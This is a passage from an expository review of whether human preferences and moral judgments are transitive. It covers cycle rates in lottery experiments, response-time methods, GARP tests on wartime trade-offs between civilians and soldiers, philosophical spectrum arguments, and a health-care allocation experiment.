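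|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15, 15, 3 | 10, 10, 10 | 27, 5, 5 | 119 of 200 (59.5%) |
| 8 | 15, 15, 5 | 10, 10, 10 | 30, 3, 3 | 42 of 200 (21%) |
| 9 (control) | 12, 12, 0 | 7, 7, 7 | 28, 0, 0 | 12 of 200 (6%) |

Across the ten designed triads, 26.5% of the 2,000 passes were cyclic, close to the 25% that random answers would give. But the students made the same choice on 68% of pairs when they saw them again, so they were not answering at random. In 366 of 1,000 cases a student gave the same three answers to a triad both times, and 117 of those (32%) were cyclic. The more consistent half of the students also had more cycles than the less consistent half, 6.2 against 4.6 out of a possible 20. If careless answers caused most of the cycles, the less consistent half should have had more.

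A cycle was the most common of the eight possible answer patterns in three of the ten triads. The clearest case is the fourth triad, where 59.5% of passes were cyclic. Butler and Pogrebna point out that a fixed ranking with random errors can make at most 25% of passes cyclic. If each answer comes from a freshly drawn ranking, the maximum is one third, with 8/27 of passes cyclic in one direction and 1/27 in the other. The observed rate is far above both limits. This comparison does not rely on Birnbaum's true-and-error model, which fitted the triad badly.

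Birnbaum reanalysed the data and estimated that 18% of people truly held the more common cycle, averaged over all 11 triads. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, accepts that this estimate largely agrees with the original findings.

Most of the cycles ran opposite to what the rule behind the design predicted, with students choosing Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z. In the fourth triad, nobody gave the predicted cycle on both passes. Regret theory, in which people anticipate how they will feel if the other option turns out better, implies cycles in the observed direction. Butler and Pogrebna had expected that their choice of expected values might push people in that direction. The experiment shows that these lotteries produce real cycles, but their cause is uncertain.

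### Evidence from response times

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, take another approach to separating cyclic preferences from noise. People decide faster and more consistently when they have a strong preference, so a slow answer is more likely to be an error. Let p(xy) be the share of times a person chooses x over y, and let F(xy)(t) be the share of those choices made within t seconds. The method concludes that the person prefers x if

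p(xy) × F(xy)(t) ≥ p(yx) × F(yx)(t) for every t

The condition requires that, for any deadline, the person chose x within it at least as often as y. If this holds for every pair in a loop of options and the revealed preferences form a cycle, the method counts the cycle as a genuine violation of transitivity.

In the brain-imaging study by Kalenscher and colleagues, Participant 26 chose the first of three gambles over the second 55% of the time, the second over the third 80%, and the third over the first 60%. The response times did not support the last of these preferences, so the cycle may be noise. Participant 27 had a cycle with rates of 65%, 90% and 60%, and the response times supported all three preferences. The triangle inequality separates the two cases in the same way, since only Participant 26's rates satisfy it.

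Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to those 30 people and to 60 people from another experiment on gambles. The share of a person's loops that were cyclic averaged 19% for the 60 people and 14% for the 30, counting only loops in which the method could establish every preference. It could do so in only 21% of loops for the 60 people and 54% for the 30. Multiplying these averages suggests that roughly 4% of all loops for the 60 people and 7.5% for the 30 were proven cyclic. The true shares could be higher, since the remaining loops are undecided.

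The loops also vary in length. Kalenscher's five gambles form only ten triads, but Alós-Ferrer and colleagues count 306 possible loops. Random answers would make 25% of three-option loops cyclic, 12.5% of four-option loops and about 6% of five-option loops, so the 19% is not comparable to a cycle rate for triads.

They conclude that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain these cycles. That holds if, as they assume, the noise averages out to zero and response times fall as the strength of preference rises. It also applies to exact choice frequencies, which the data only estimate. Participant 27's rate of 60% was 12 choices out of 20, and a fair coin would come up heads at least 12 times in 20 tosses about a quarter of the time. Some of the cycles the method counts as genuine could therefore be due to chance in a small sample.

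The most common cycles look like attribute switching. People repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much worse chance for a much larger prize, which returned them to the gamble they started with. This is the reverse of the cycle Tversky predicted, because these people ignored small differences in the prize, whereas his participants ignored small differences in probability. A lexicographic semiorder that compares prizes first would produce this pattern, and so could the similarity heuristic.

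### Why the choice of items matters

None of these experiments drew its items at random. Suppose one did, and the options' scores on the first attribute were spread evenly over some range and unrelated to their scores on the second. For a lexicographic semiorder to produce a cycle, the middle option on the first attribute must be within the threshold of both others, while those two are further apart than the threshold. This happens in at most a quarter of random triads. The order on the second attribute must also be the exact reverse of the order on the first, which happens one time in six. Someone who followed the rule perfectly would therefore give cyclic answers on at most 1 triad in 24, or 4.2%. With a threshold of a tenth of the range, the figure would be 0.4%.

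If every gain on one attribute comes with a loss on the other, as in Tversky's gambles, the second condition always holds and the maximum rises to 25%. An experimenter who also controls the spacing can make the same person give cyclic answers every time they go through a triad.

Choosing the likelier winner should also produce cycles only rarely. Butler cites an estimate that at most 1 in 56 lottery triads of the relevant kind would produce a cycle in someone who follows that rule. In his experiment with Pogrebna, changing the prizes of two lotteries by a few pounds cut the cycle rate from 59.5% to 21%. A cycle rate thus depends on the items at least as much as on the respondent. These rules should produce few cycles on moral questions not designed to provoke them, and most of the cycles that do appear are likely to come from ties and noise.

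## Direct tests of transitivity in human moral judgment

Researchers have tested transitivity far less often in moral judgments than in choices between gambles. Two studies come closest to a direct test. In one, 28 people compared pairs of moral violations, and the experimenters fitted transitive models to each person's answers. In the other, 1,745 people decided how a war should end, and the experimenters looked for contradictions among their choices. People's answers were largely consistent in both studies, but neither result can be converted into a rate of cyclic answers.

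### Pairs of moral violations

*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues, 2025) used seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that people share distinct moral concerns but weigh them differently. Each question compared a violation of one principle with a violation of another. The table lists the principles as Wasson and colleagues define them, with examples from a standard set of one-sentence vignettes (Clifford and colleagues, 2015).

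| Principle | What it requires | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Physical care | Care for other people's physical well-being | A boy throws rocks at grazing cows |
| Emotional care | Care for other people's feelings | A girl laughs at a student who forgets her lines in a play |
| Fairness | Avoid favouritism and discrimination | A professor gives a student a bad grade out of dislike |
| Liberty | Respect other people's freedom | A man forbids his wife to wear clothes he has not approved |
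| Authority | Respect family, elders and leaders | A staff member talks over the mayor's speech |
| Loyalty | Put one's own group first | A coach celebrates with the team that has just beaten his |
| Sanctity | Uphold religious and cultural purity | A morgue employee eats pizza off a dead body |

The experimenters used repeated trials on the 21 pairs of principles to estimate how often each person judged one kind of violation worse than another. They then tested three models: the weak utility model, a stricter version of it that allows very little noise, and the general random utility model. All 28 people's answers were consistent with both the weak utility model and the general random utility model, but the strict version did badly. A Bayesian comparison favoured the general random utility model, in which a person's ranking may change from one answer to the next. Regenwetter, Currie and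 colleagues call this the first mathematically correct direct test of whether moral preferences are transitive. They had wondered whether political polarisation and the chaotic responses to COVID-19 were signs of irrational moral judgment. They concluded that people disagree widely and are unsure of their own views, but are not incoherent.

With seven options, the weak utility model permits only 0.24% of all possible combinations of probabilities, so a person with firm but haphazard opinions would almost certainly fail these tests.

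However, someone who flipped a coin for every answer would also satisfy the weak utility model, because they would pick each violation half the time. They would satisfy the general random utility model too, because a person who used all 5,040 rankings equally often would have the same probabilities. The coin flipper would fail only the strict version, so their results would match those of the 28 people on all three models. The best evidence that the 28 people were not guessing is that, according to Wasson and colleagues, most of them ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad. A coin flipper would put any given principle at the top only one time in seven.

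### From model fit to cycle rate

People whose answers are consistent with the weak utility model can have very different cycle rates. On a single triad, if a person's answers to the three pairs are independent, she can fit the model and still give a cycle in up to 50% of passes, twice the 25% expected from guessing. She reaches 50% if she always judges x worse than y and y worse than z, but picks at random between x and z. Someone who also satisfies the general random utility model, as all 28 people did, could still give a cycle in up to 31% of passes. A person can also fail the strict version of the weak utility model and never give a cycle. For example, she might be undecided between two violations that are adjacent in her ranking and certain about the other 20 pairs. Her answers then fit a ranking whichever way she answers the undecided pair.

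A plausible respondent lies between these extremes. Suppose she always judges physical harm the worst violation and disloyalty the least bad, and guesses on every other pair. No triad that includes either of them can be cyclic, which leaves only ten of the 35. On average, a quarter of those ten will be cyclic, so her expected cycle rate is 2.5 in 35, or 7.1%, well below 25% even though she has no opinion about ten of the 21 pairs. Two principles that nearly everyone places at opposite ends will therefore lower the cycle rate for the whole list.

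The choice of examples can create such a pair. In all six sets of vignettes that Wasson and colleagues took from Clifford's collection, human raters had scored the physical harm as more wrong than the disloyalty, by 0.8 to 1.3 points on a five-point scale. Vignettes with equally serious violations would be a harder test.

The sample is also small. If 10% of people had cyclic moral preferences and the test detected all of them, a random sample of 28 would still include none about 5% of the time. If the test detected only three quarters of them, roughly the rate for a similar test in simulations with gambles, there would be about a 5% chance of detecting none even if 13% of people had such preferences. Cyclic preferences over these principles are therefore unlikely to be common, but perhaps one person in eight could have them.

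Combining answers to different vignettes can also hide cycles. Wasson and colleagues cite the study as an example of moral research that combines answers across items, conditions or blocks. Suppose someone always judges three acts in a cycle, and always judges three other acts, which violate the same three principles, in the reverse cycle. If an analyst treats both sets as repetitions of the same questions, every proportion comes out at 50% and both models fit perfectly. The analyst learns something about the person's average view of the principles, but misses that her judgments of the acts were cyclic every time.

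If a person's answers fit the general random utility model on each set of vignettes, her combined answers fit it too, because a mixture of mixtures of rankings is still a mixture of rankings. But combining answers can make her fail the weak utility model. Wasson and colleagues give an example in which P(xy), P(yz) and P(xz) are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 on one set and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 on another. The first set fits the ranking xyz and the second fits yzx, but the averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which form a cycle. Since all 28 people passed both tests, the concern here is that averaging may have hidden cycles rather than created them.

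### Choosing between civilians and soldiers

In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) recruited a much larger group of US adults online. Participants read about a war that country A is certain to win. A can fight on with conventional weapons, which will kill many soldiers on both sides, or bomb the enemy's cities, which kills civilians but ends the war sooner. It can also combine the two. Participants chose the combination of deaths that felt morally right to them.

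The 21 scenarios put between two million and seven million soldiers at risk. Saving all of them would require between one million and six million civilian deaths, with each death saving between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. Six scenarios offered only the two extremes, while the other 15 also offered compromises, with up to seven options per scenario.

Each participant went through the scenarios twice. In the baseline framing, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other framing, 845 participants were told that the civilians had supported the war, and 900 were told that the soldiers had volunteered. The session of 42 choices took about 15 minutes.

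### How GARP works

These are choices from menus, so there are no triads to score. Guzmán and colleagues used the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which economists developed to check whether a shopper's purchases at different prices could all come from one set of preferences. The analyst draws two kinds of conclusion from the choices:

- If a person chooses x when y is on the menu, she regards x as at least as right as y.
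- If x saves more people than y in one group and no fewer in the other, she regards x as strictly better than y, whether or not she ever had to choose between them.

The analyst then links these comparisons into chains. GARP requires that if a chain leads from x to y, with each outcome at least as right as the next, no other comparison or chain implies that y is strictly better than x.

Two of the scenarios that Guzmán and colleagues list in their supplement are enough to produce a violation. In both, seven million soldiers are at risk, but saving them all requires two million civilian deaths in scenario A and four million in scenario B. Each pair below gives the number of civilians spared, then the number of soldiers saved, in millions.

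| Scenario | Options |
|---|---|
| A | (2, 0), (1, 3), (0, 7) |
| B | (4, 0), (3, 1), (2, 3), (1, 5), (0, 7) |

Suppose a person chooses (1, 3) in scenario A, when (0, 7) was also available. She therefore regards (1, 3) as at least as right as (0, 7). In scenario B she chooses (0, 7) when (1, 5) was available, so she regards (0, 7) as at least as right as (1, 5). But (1, 5) is strictly better than (1, 3), because it spares as many civilians and saves two million more soldiers. So (0, 7) is strictly better than (1, 3), which contradicts her first choice.

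The number of violations grows much faster than the number of bad choices. Guzmán and colleagues count one violation for every pair of outcomes in a circular chain, plus one for each outcome paired with itself. The chain above has three outcomes, so it counts as six violations. In one of their examples, three choices create a chain of five outcomes, which counts as 15 violations. The maximum over 21 scenarios is 152.

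### Pass rates

Most people never violated GARP. The table shows the share with no violations in each framing. "Compromisers" chose an intermediate option at least once in that framing, and "flip-floppers" chose only extremes but switched between them. For comparison, the experimenters simulated agents that made one random mistake but were otherwise consistent, and agents that copied the answer of a participant chosen at random for each scenario.

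| Respondents | Baseline | Civilians supported the war | Soldiers volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 71% | 78% | 77% |
| Compromisers | 59% | 64% | 58% |
| Flip-floppers | 53% | 67% | 54% |
| Simulated, one mistake | 39% | 39% | 36% |
| Simulated, copied answers | about 0% | 1% | about 0% |

These are the supplement's figures. The main article gives the 77% and 78% the other way round.

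Simulated agents that answered at random had a median of 61 violations, compared with zero for the participants. The agents that copied answers responded to the number of lives at stake just as participants did on average, but they still had a median of 45 in the baseline. People's low counts therefore required each person's choices to be consistent with one another, in addition to a general tendency to save more soldiers when each civilian death saves more of them.

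Between 36% and 39% of the one-mistake agents had no GARP violations, so the test often fails to detect a single mistake, and a person with no violations may still have made one. Even so, compromisers had no violations more often than these agents did, by about 20 percentage points or more.

The pass rates for all participants include people who could not fail. Someone who always spares every civilian, or always saves every soldier, never violates GARP, whatever the numbers. 367 people (21%) gave the same extreme answer in all 42 scenarios, and others did so in only one framing. Excluding these people from the baseline lowers the pass rate from 71% to between 53% and 59%, the rates for flip-floppers and compromisers, which implies that roughly a third of participants passed the baseline automatically. The lower figures are a fairer measure of how consistently people trade one group's lives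 against another's.

Most people also responded coherently to the change of framing. Guzmán and colleagues counted it as incoherent to sacrifice fewer civilians when the civilians had supported the war, or more civilians when the soldiers had volunteered. Sixty-nine per cent of participants never did either, compared with under 1% of agents that copied answers. Most participants (78%) changed some answers between framings, and 49% of those had no violations in either framing. An analyst who pooled the two framings could find contradictions in such a person's choices, even though the only change was who had consented to the war.

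### What passing GARP leaves open

Testing for GARP violations differs slightly from counting cyclic triads, partly because of ties. In forced choices between pairs, ties can produce cycles. GARP treats each choice as showing only that the chosen outcome is at least as right as the others, so a cycle made up entirely of ties is not a violation. The same judgments could therefore produce cycles in one experiment and no GARP violations in the other.

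The number of attributes matters even more. Economists distinguish a weak axiom, which forbids direct contradictions between two choices, from a strong axiom, which adds transitivity. In *Transitivity of preferences: When does it matter?*, Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock work out the prices and incomes at which a shopper could satisfy the weak axiom but violate the strong one. This cannot happen with only two goods and straight-line menus, because any cycle already contains a direct contradiction between two of the choices.

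The war dilemma has two goods, civilian lives and soldiers' lives, and its menus are straight lines rounded to the nearest million. A person who passes has avoided contradicting herself between pairs of scenarios, which in a dilemma of this shape almost guarantees that her choices are transitive. A cycle in which no two choices conflict therefore had hardly any chance to appear. Rounding might allow a few exceptions, but the three-choice example in the supplement is not one, because its choices in scenarios A and B contradict each other.

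Another problem is that GARP treats some different outcomes as identical. Participants saw numbers of deaths, but the analysis uses lives spared out of the number at stake, so the outcome (0, 7) means two million dead civilians in scenario A and four million in scenario B. Someone who judges outcomes by the number of deaths could make both of the choices in the example without contradicting herself. She might think it best that one million civilians and four million soldiers die, second best that two million civilians die, third best that four million civilians die, and rank every other option on the two menus below these.

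The scoring can also miss a contradiction. Suppose that in scenario A a person refuses to kill one million civilians to save three million of seven million soldiers, so all seven million soldiers die. In scenario B, she kills one million civilians to save only one million soldiers. She has accepted a worse trade than the one she refused, and no ranking of outcomes by deaths fits both choices if fewer deaths are always better. Yet GARP allows this pair of choices, (2, 0) and then (3, 1). The published pass rates do not show how often either problem arose.

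Guzmán and colleagues discuss a related limitation. They assume that preferences are "well-behaved", which includes the condition that saving more people is always better. Some such assumption is needed, because a person who was indifferent between all outcomes could make any choices without contradicting herself. The condition seems reasonable for most participants, but someone who cared mainly about sharing the losses equally might reject it. GARP could then count her as inconsistent even though she was following a ranking of her own. This error makes people look less rational than they are, so it cannot explain the high pass rates.

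They interpret these rates as evidence that the mind weighs competing moral values and picks the best available balance. They think no inflexible rule could produce compromises that satisfy GARP, but at least one can, which is to always choose the point halfway along an unrounded menu. That point maximizes c × s, where c is the number of civilians spared and s the number of soldiers saved, so a person who follows the rule satisfies GARP perfectly even if she never compares outcomes. The average participant did not follow this rule, since the share of soldiers saved rose with the number saved per civilian. Some individuals may have, and their consistent choices would be little evidence of how they rank deaths.

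Each participant also saw each scenario only once per framing, so we cannot tell how many of the violations came from slips and how many from settled but inconsistent views.

### Other studies of moral comparisons

Published cycle rates for people comparing moral violations are very scarce, apart from life-saving choices that researchers designed to provoke cycles. This is not for lack of pairwise data. Blumenau and Lauderdale asked survey respondents in the UK and the US to compare pairs of vignettes, each describing a violation of one of five moral foundations. They wanted to know whether liberals and conservatives differ in their moral intuitions, and analysed the answers with a Bradley–Terry model. In its basic form, this model gives each option a positive score w and assumes that

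P(xy) = wₓ / (wₓ + wᵧ)

The model assumes a single scale, so estimating the scores does not test whether one exists. But the model also makes a testable prediction that cycles are equally common in both directions, because the chance of a cycle in each direction is the product of the three scores divided by the product of their three pairwise sums. A clear imbalance would count against the model, though either ties or cyclic preferences could cause it.

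Other research has found moral judgments to be unstable in ways that are not cyclic. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues ran six studies with 719 people, using dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. Which of two actions people judged more moral could depend on how the question was asked, even when the different ways of asking should have been equivalent. Hao and Lewis, in *Ethical choice reversals*, report that the context of a choice can also reverse people's preferences when the interests of different people or groups conflict.

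A person can be transitive under each way of asking and still reverse her ranking between them. Her cycle rate would be zero under both, although combining her answers from the two could produce cycles. Many existing studies asked people to rate moral violations one at a time, but these studies cannot replace direct tests of transitivity. Ratings always yield a ranking, possibly with ties, so they can never contain a cycle, and the same people might rank the violations differently when comparing them in pairs.

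## Sequences of small steps from great harms to minor ones

Most of the tests so far found few cycles in people's moral answers, but the philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin devised sequences of outcomes that lead many people to cyclic judgments even after careful thought. They took these judgments as evidence that "better than" and "worse than" are not transitive. If they are right, cyclic answers to moral questions are not necessarily mistakes.

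### The spectrum argument

In a spectrum sequence, each step makes the harm slightly milder and the number of people harmed much larger. *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* (Nebel 2018) gives a version that increases the number of years instead of the number of people. It starts with one year of excruciating agony, then two years of slightly milder pain, then four years of pain slightly milder still. After 25 steps it reaches 33,554,432 years of something like a hangnail. The table adapts this sequence to people, doubling their number and making the harm 15% less severe at each step.

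| Outcome | People harmed | Severity for each | Severity × people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 2 | 85 | 170 |
| C | 4 | 72 | 289 |
| M | 4,096 | 14 | 58,262 |
| Z | 33,554,432 | 1.7 | 57.7 million |

The argument has two premises about these outcomes:

- Each outcome is worse than the one before it, so B is worse than A, C is worse than B, and so on down to Z.
- Z is not worse than A, because a hangnail for each of 33 million people is not worse than one person's agony.

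If "worse than" were transitive, the 25 steps would together imply that Z is worse than A. Anyone who accepts both premises must therefore reject transitivity. Many people also judge A worse than Z, which gives a strict cycle.

The steps are plausible because numbers seem to matter when harms are nearly equal. A review of Temkin's 2012 book *Rethinking the Good* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives an example with two groups of cancer patients. If one group has a slightly milder cancer but is much larger, it seems better for that group to go into remission.

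The sequence has to reach a mild harm in a finite number of steps. *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* discusses Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve's objection that an earlier formulation did not guarantee this. If the first step made the harm 15% milder, the second 7.5%, the third 3.75% and so on, the severity would never fall below 72. The sequence in the table avoids the problem because every step reduces the severity by the same proportion.

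A person who accepts both premises may judge few or many triads cyclically. The 26 outcomes form 2,600 triads. If she judges the later outcome worse in every pair except A and Z, only 24 triads (0.9%) are cyclic. If she judges the later outcome worse when the two are up to 12 steps apart, and the earlier one worse when they are further apart, 728 triads (28%) are cyclic, which is the maximum for 26 outcomes.

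### Giving up the end point or a step

One way to keep transitivity is to accept that Z is worse than A. Someone who measures badness by multiplying severity by the number of people affected already believes this, since her total rises by 70% at every step. She can add that nobody can picture 33 million people, so our sense that their hangnails matter less than one person's agony may be unreliable. Nebel is open to this answer but finds it hard to accept, because it implies that enough hangnails would be worse than any amount of torture.

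The opposite answer is that no amount of mild discomfort can be worse than extreme suffering. *Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering* (Vinding, 2022) surveys views of this kind. On such a view, at least one step in the sequence must fail, which means that for some pair of neighbouring harms, one only 15% milder than the other, the milder harm to any number of people could not be worse than the graver harm to a few. It seems arbitrary to draw that line at any particular step.

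Thomas (2022), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, argues that the line may be vague, like the line between tall and not tall. One millimetre never seems to make someone tall, yet enough of them do. Thomas discusses pleasures, but the same reasoning applies to harms. Suppose that any harm above some line is worse than any number of harms below it, that harms on the same side of the line are compared by their totals, and that the line could equally well fall at any of the 25 steps. Then the claim that B is worse than A is true on 24 of the 25 ways of drawing the line (96%), and so is the matching claim about every other step. Each claim is nearly true, which would explain why it is so convincing, but no way of drawing the line makes all 25 true.

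In a forced-choice experiment, someone who held that view might give whichever answer is true on most ways of drawing the line. She would then judge the later of two outcomes worse if they were up to 12 steps apart, and the earlier one worse otherwise. Her cycle rate would be 28%, even though every way of drawing the line gives a transitive ranking. She could avoid the cycles only by picking one line and keeping to it, or by declining to answer some questions.

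Rachels and the philosopher Derek Parfit objected that spectrum arguments differ from puzzles about tallness, because each step in a spectrum sequence supposedly makes things worse, while each step in those puzzles supposedly makes no difference. Thomas replies that any spectrum argument contains a puzzle like the ones about tallness. A level of severity counts as "grave" if enough people suffering at that level would be worse than outcome A. The severity in B is grave. If one level is grave, the next seems to be grave too, because more people could make up for the small reduction in severity. But the severity of a hangnail is not grave. Thomas leaves open whether vagueness is the best answer to every spectrum argument, but the reply shows that the difference Parfit and Rachels pointed to is no reason to rule that answer out.

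Another way to block a step is to say that some neighbouring outcomes are incommensurable, meaning that neither is worse and they are not equally bad. *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* (Handfield, 2013) combines this idea with a rule of thumb that favours the status quo. Incommensurability alone does not explain why the milder, more widespread harm seems the worse of the two. To explain this, Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) argue that in Parfit's sequence of ever larger populations with ever poorer lives, some populations are only "almost better" than the one before, and that "almost better" is not transitive.

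Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018) point out in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments* that appeals to vagueness and to incommensurability share a drawback. Either one must be "radical" to block the argument in its usual form. A mild form would not be enough. If C were incommensurable with B only because it harmed just four people, we could raise the number to 400 or four million and restart the argument. To prevent this, there must be at least one step where the lesser harm would not be definitely worse however many people suffered it, which is hard to believe when the two harms are nearly equal.

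### A shortcut behind the steps

Voorhoeve and Binmore's *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* offers a psychological explanation, starting from a case by the philosopher Warren Quinn. Alice wears a machine that gives her a continuous electric shock, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week she can turn it up one setting and receive $10,000, but she can never turn it down. Each increase seems worth the money, yet at setting 1,000 she would give back all the money to return to zero.

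In Quinn's version, neighbouring settings feel exactly the same. Voorhoeve and Binmore show that this cannot hold for every step, because if setting 0 is painless and no step changes how Alice feels, then setting 1,000 must be painless too. In a revised version, some steps increase the pain slightly, but never enough to outweigh $10,000. They think Alice then uses the similarity heuristic. Neighbouring settings look alike in pain but different in money, so she ignores the pain and takes the money. When she compares the first setting with the last, the pain she ignored at each step adds up and decides her choice.

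Voorhoeve and Binmore regard the resulting cycle as a mistake, partly because it leaves Alice badly off and partly because her preferences change when someone describes the same choice differently. To avoid the heuristic, she could compare each setting with a distant one, such as 0, and decide how much money would make her indifferent between the two. These amounts give a transitive ranking, but they would do so whatever she thought about pairs, so the remedy is not decisive. Voorhoeve and Binmore therefore recommend checking the ranking against direct choices between widely spaced settings, repeating the exercise from a different starting point, and revising whichever answers seem least trustworthy.

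When Tversky told participants that their choices were intransitive, they typically reacted as Voorhoeve and Binmore did and thought they had made a mistake somewhere. But Voorhoeve and Binmore accept that people may not know which choice was wrong, and may feel drawn to the same answers when they go through the pairs again. Arithmetical slips are different in this respect, because they usually lose their appeal once someone points them out.

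People could also accept the steps from A to Z without using the heuristic. Someone who ignores severity at each step because it hardly changes will judge B worse than A, and so will someone who gives severity full weight and multiplies it by the number of people. Showing that a shortcut leads to a judgment does not discredit the judgment if careful reasoning supports it too.

### Whether a cyclic judgment could be correct

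Temkin explains cycles by saying that the value of an outcome can depend on what we compare it with. Numbers matter most when two harms are nearly equal and hardly matter when one is torture and the other a hangnail. Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, argues that on its most plausible interpretations this idea is necessary for intransitivity but not sufficient. Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, argues that it is not necessary, because transitivity can fail even when every outcome keeps the same value in every comparison, provided that the value has several dimensions and we do not simply add them up.

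Muñoz illustrates this with 100 populations, each ten times as large as the one before but with a slightly lower average quality of life, falling from 100 to 1. Each population's average and total quality of life are fixed. If the averages of two populations differ by less than 99 points, the one with the larger total is better. If they differ by 99 points, the one with the higher average is better. Each population is therefore better than the one before it, but population 1 is better than population 100. A person who followed this rule would give cyclic answers on the 98 triads that include both population 1 and population 100, out of 161,700 triads in all (0.06%). Her cycle rate over the whole list would be close to zero even though her view was cyclic.

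Examples like this provide the best case for accepting cycles. A person who follows such a rule applies the same values every time, gives the same answers when asked again, and can explain each one. She learns nothing new about the outcomes when someone points out that her answers form a cycle. To remove it, she would have to believe something that seems false to her, such as that enough hangnails are worse than torture, or that at some step no number of people can make up for a 15% reduction in severity. She may reasonably be more confident of her judgments about the cases than of a general principle about "worse than".

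The argument's weak point is its rule, which resembles the lexicographic semiorder used by the employer in Tversky's example, who ignored small gaps in IQ because test scores are unreliable. In Muñoz's example we know the quality of life exactly, so we have no such reason to prefer the larger total when the averages differ by 98 points but not when they differ by 99. Muñoz calls the rule simplistic and offers it only to show that fixed values can produce cycles, but a defender of cycles needs a rule that is plausible in its own right.

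Ordinary language also counts against cycles. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023) observe that it sounds contradictory to say that the soup is better than the salad and the salad better than the dessert, but the soup isn't better than the dessert. Temkin grants that "better than" has a transitive sense, but thinks that the relation that matters for our choices may not be transitive. If that relation forms a cycle through all the available outcomes, each of them is worse than some other, and we cannot decide what to do from comparisons alone. For this kind of reason, Handfield thinks that rejecting transitivity very likely leads to scepticism about practical reason.

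Nebel has an objection that does not assume transitivity. He adds three years of ecstasy to every life in his sequence of pains, enough to make the first life, with its one year of agony, neither good nor bad overall. If the steps are right, each life is worse than the one before, and at some point, perhaps at the fourth life, the lives become bad. Nebel assumes that anything worse than something bad is itself bad, so every later life is bad, including the last. But people who accept the cycle also judge the first life worse than the last, so the first life must be bad too, although Nebel designed it to be neutral.

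People who accept cycles could reply that if "bad" means "worse than something neutral", Nebel's assumption is just a case of transitivity. His best answer is that if we have strong reason to want one outcome, and even stronger reason to want a second, it would be very strange if we had no strong reason to want the second. He admits that this doesn't prove his assumption, but having to give it up is a further drawback of accepting cycles.

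Some moral views, like the coffee drinker's indifference, violate transitivity without a strict cycle. *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value* (Muñoz 2022) discusses John Taurek's view that the numbers should not count when we must choose between saving many people and saving a few. Suppose that saving Ann is exactly as good as saving Bob, and that saving Bob and Carl is better than saving Bob alone. Transitivity then implies that saving Bob and Carl is better than saving Ann, which Taurek denies. Muñoz concludes that Taurek's view is incompatible with transitivity, but that this does not doom it. Someone who agreed with Taurek might still produce a cycle by chance if forced to pick one option from each pair.

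According to Muñoz, almost all philosophers who discuss transitivity accept it. *The Costs of Transitivity* (2015) agrees with Temkin that transitivity conflicts with judgments many of us hold firmly, but finds only one of his examples, which involves infinity, seriously troubling. On this majority view, at least one answer in a strict cycle is wrong, but the view doesn't settle which. In a spectrum sequence, experts who agree that one of the judgments must be rejected still disagree about whether it should be the one about the end points or one about a step.

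### Rare cycles and noisy judgment

In *Intransitivity Is Invisible*, Robin Hanson gives a reason to keep assuming transitivity even if it sometimes fails. He compares moral intuitions to reports of alien spaceships. If one in a million people who look at the clouds wrongly reports a spaceship, and one in a billion really sees one, it would take an enormous amount of data to identify the real sightings. Moral intuitions vary between cultures, occasions and ways of asking, so they must contain many errors, and errors produce cycles. Hanson argues that because most moral intuitions are transitive, error best explains any particular cycle, even if some moral truths are cyclic.

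This argument works well for randomly chosen comparisons that people answer once. Hanson also says that error would produce about as many cycles as we observe, but cites no study for it. Random error is a less convincing explanation when many people give the same cycle on a particular set of questions, or when one person keeps giving it. Repeating the questions can show that such a cycle is stable, but not that it is correct, because a shortcut like the similarity heuristic can also make people wrong in the same way every time. Hanson's conclusion about moral truth could therefore hold even where random error does not explain the answers.

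### An experiment on health-care priorities

In *Similarity and the Trustworthiness of Distributive Judgments*, Voorhoeve, Stefánsson and Wallace (2018) tested whether people use the similarity heuristic in moral choices. They recruited 82 people in London, nearly three quarters of them students, and asked which of two groups of patients Britain's National Health Service should treat. All the patients were in their mid-thirties and would have a normal lifespan. Treatment would return them to perfect health, and without it they would live in reduced health. The experimenters measured well-being on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health). Each participant made 16 choices three times, in random order, with an average of 15 other choices between repetitions of the same choice.

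Ten of the choices covered every pairing of these five groups:

| Group | Patients | Well-being if untreated | Gain for each patient | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.40 |
| 2 | 27 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 19 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 2.47 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 2.55 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 2.64 |

In every pair, treating the smaller group does more good in total and helps the people who are worse off. Someone who wants to maximize total well-being, give priority to the worst off or reduce inequality would therefore choose the smaller group. But neighbouring groups differ by only 0.04 or 0.05 in the gain for each patient, while the numbers of patients look quite different, so a person using the similarity heuristic would treat the larger group. When the groups are further apart, the difference in health is easier to see, and she may switch to the smaller one.

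Another choice tested whether participants were paying attention. They could treat 31 patients who would each gain 0.86, or 14 who were less ill and would each gain 0.65, so the first option was better in every respect. Seventy-six of the 82 participants chose it all three times, three chose it twice, one chose it once and two never did. Participants therefore chose the worse option in 11 of 246 answers, or 4.5%. The three people who chose it at least twice gave eight of those 11 answers, and Voorhoeve and colleagues left them out of the main analysis. The low rate suggests that few participants answered carelessly, but performance on such an easy question is weak evidence of how often they wavered on hard ones.

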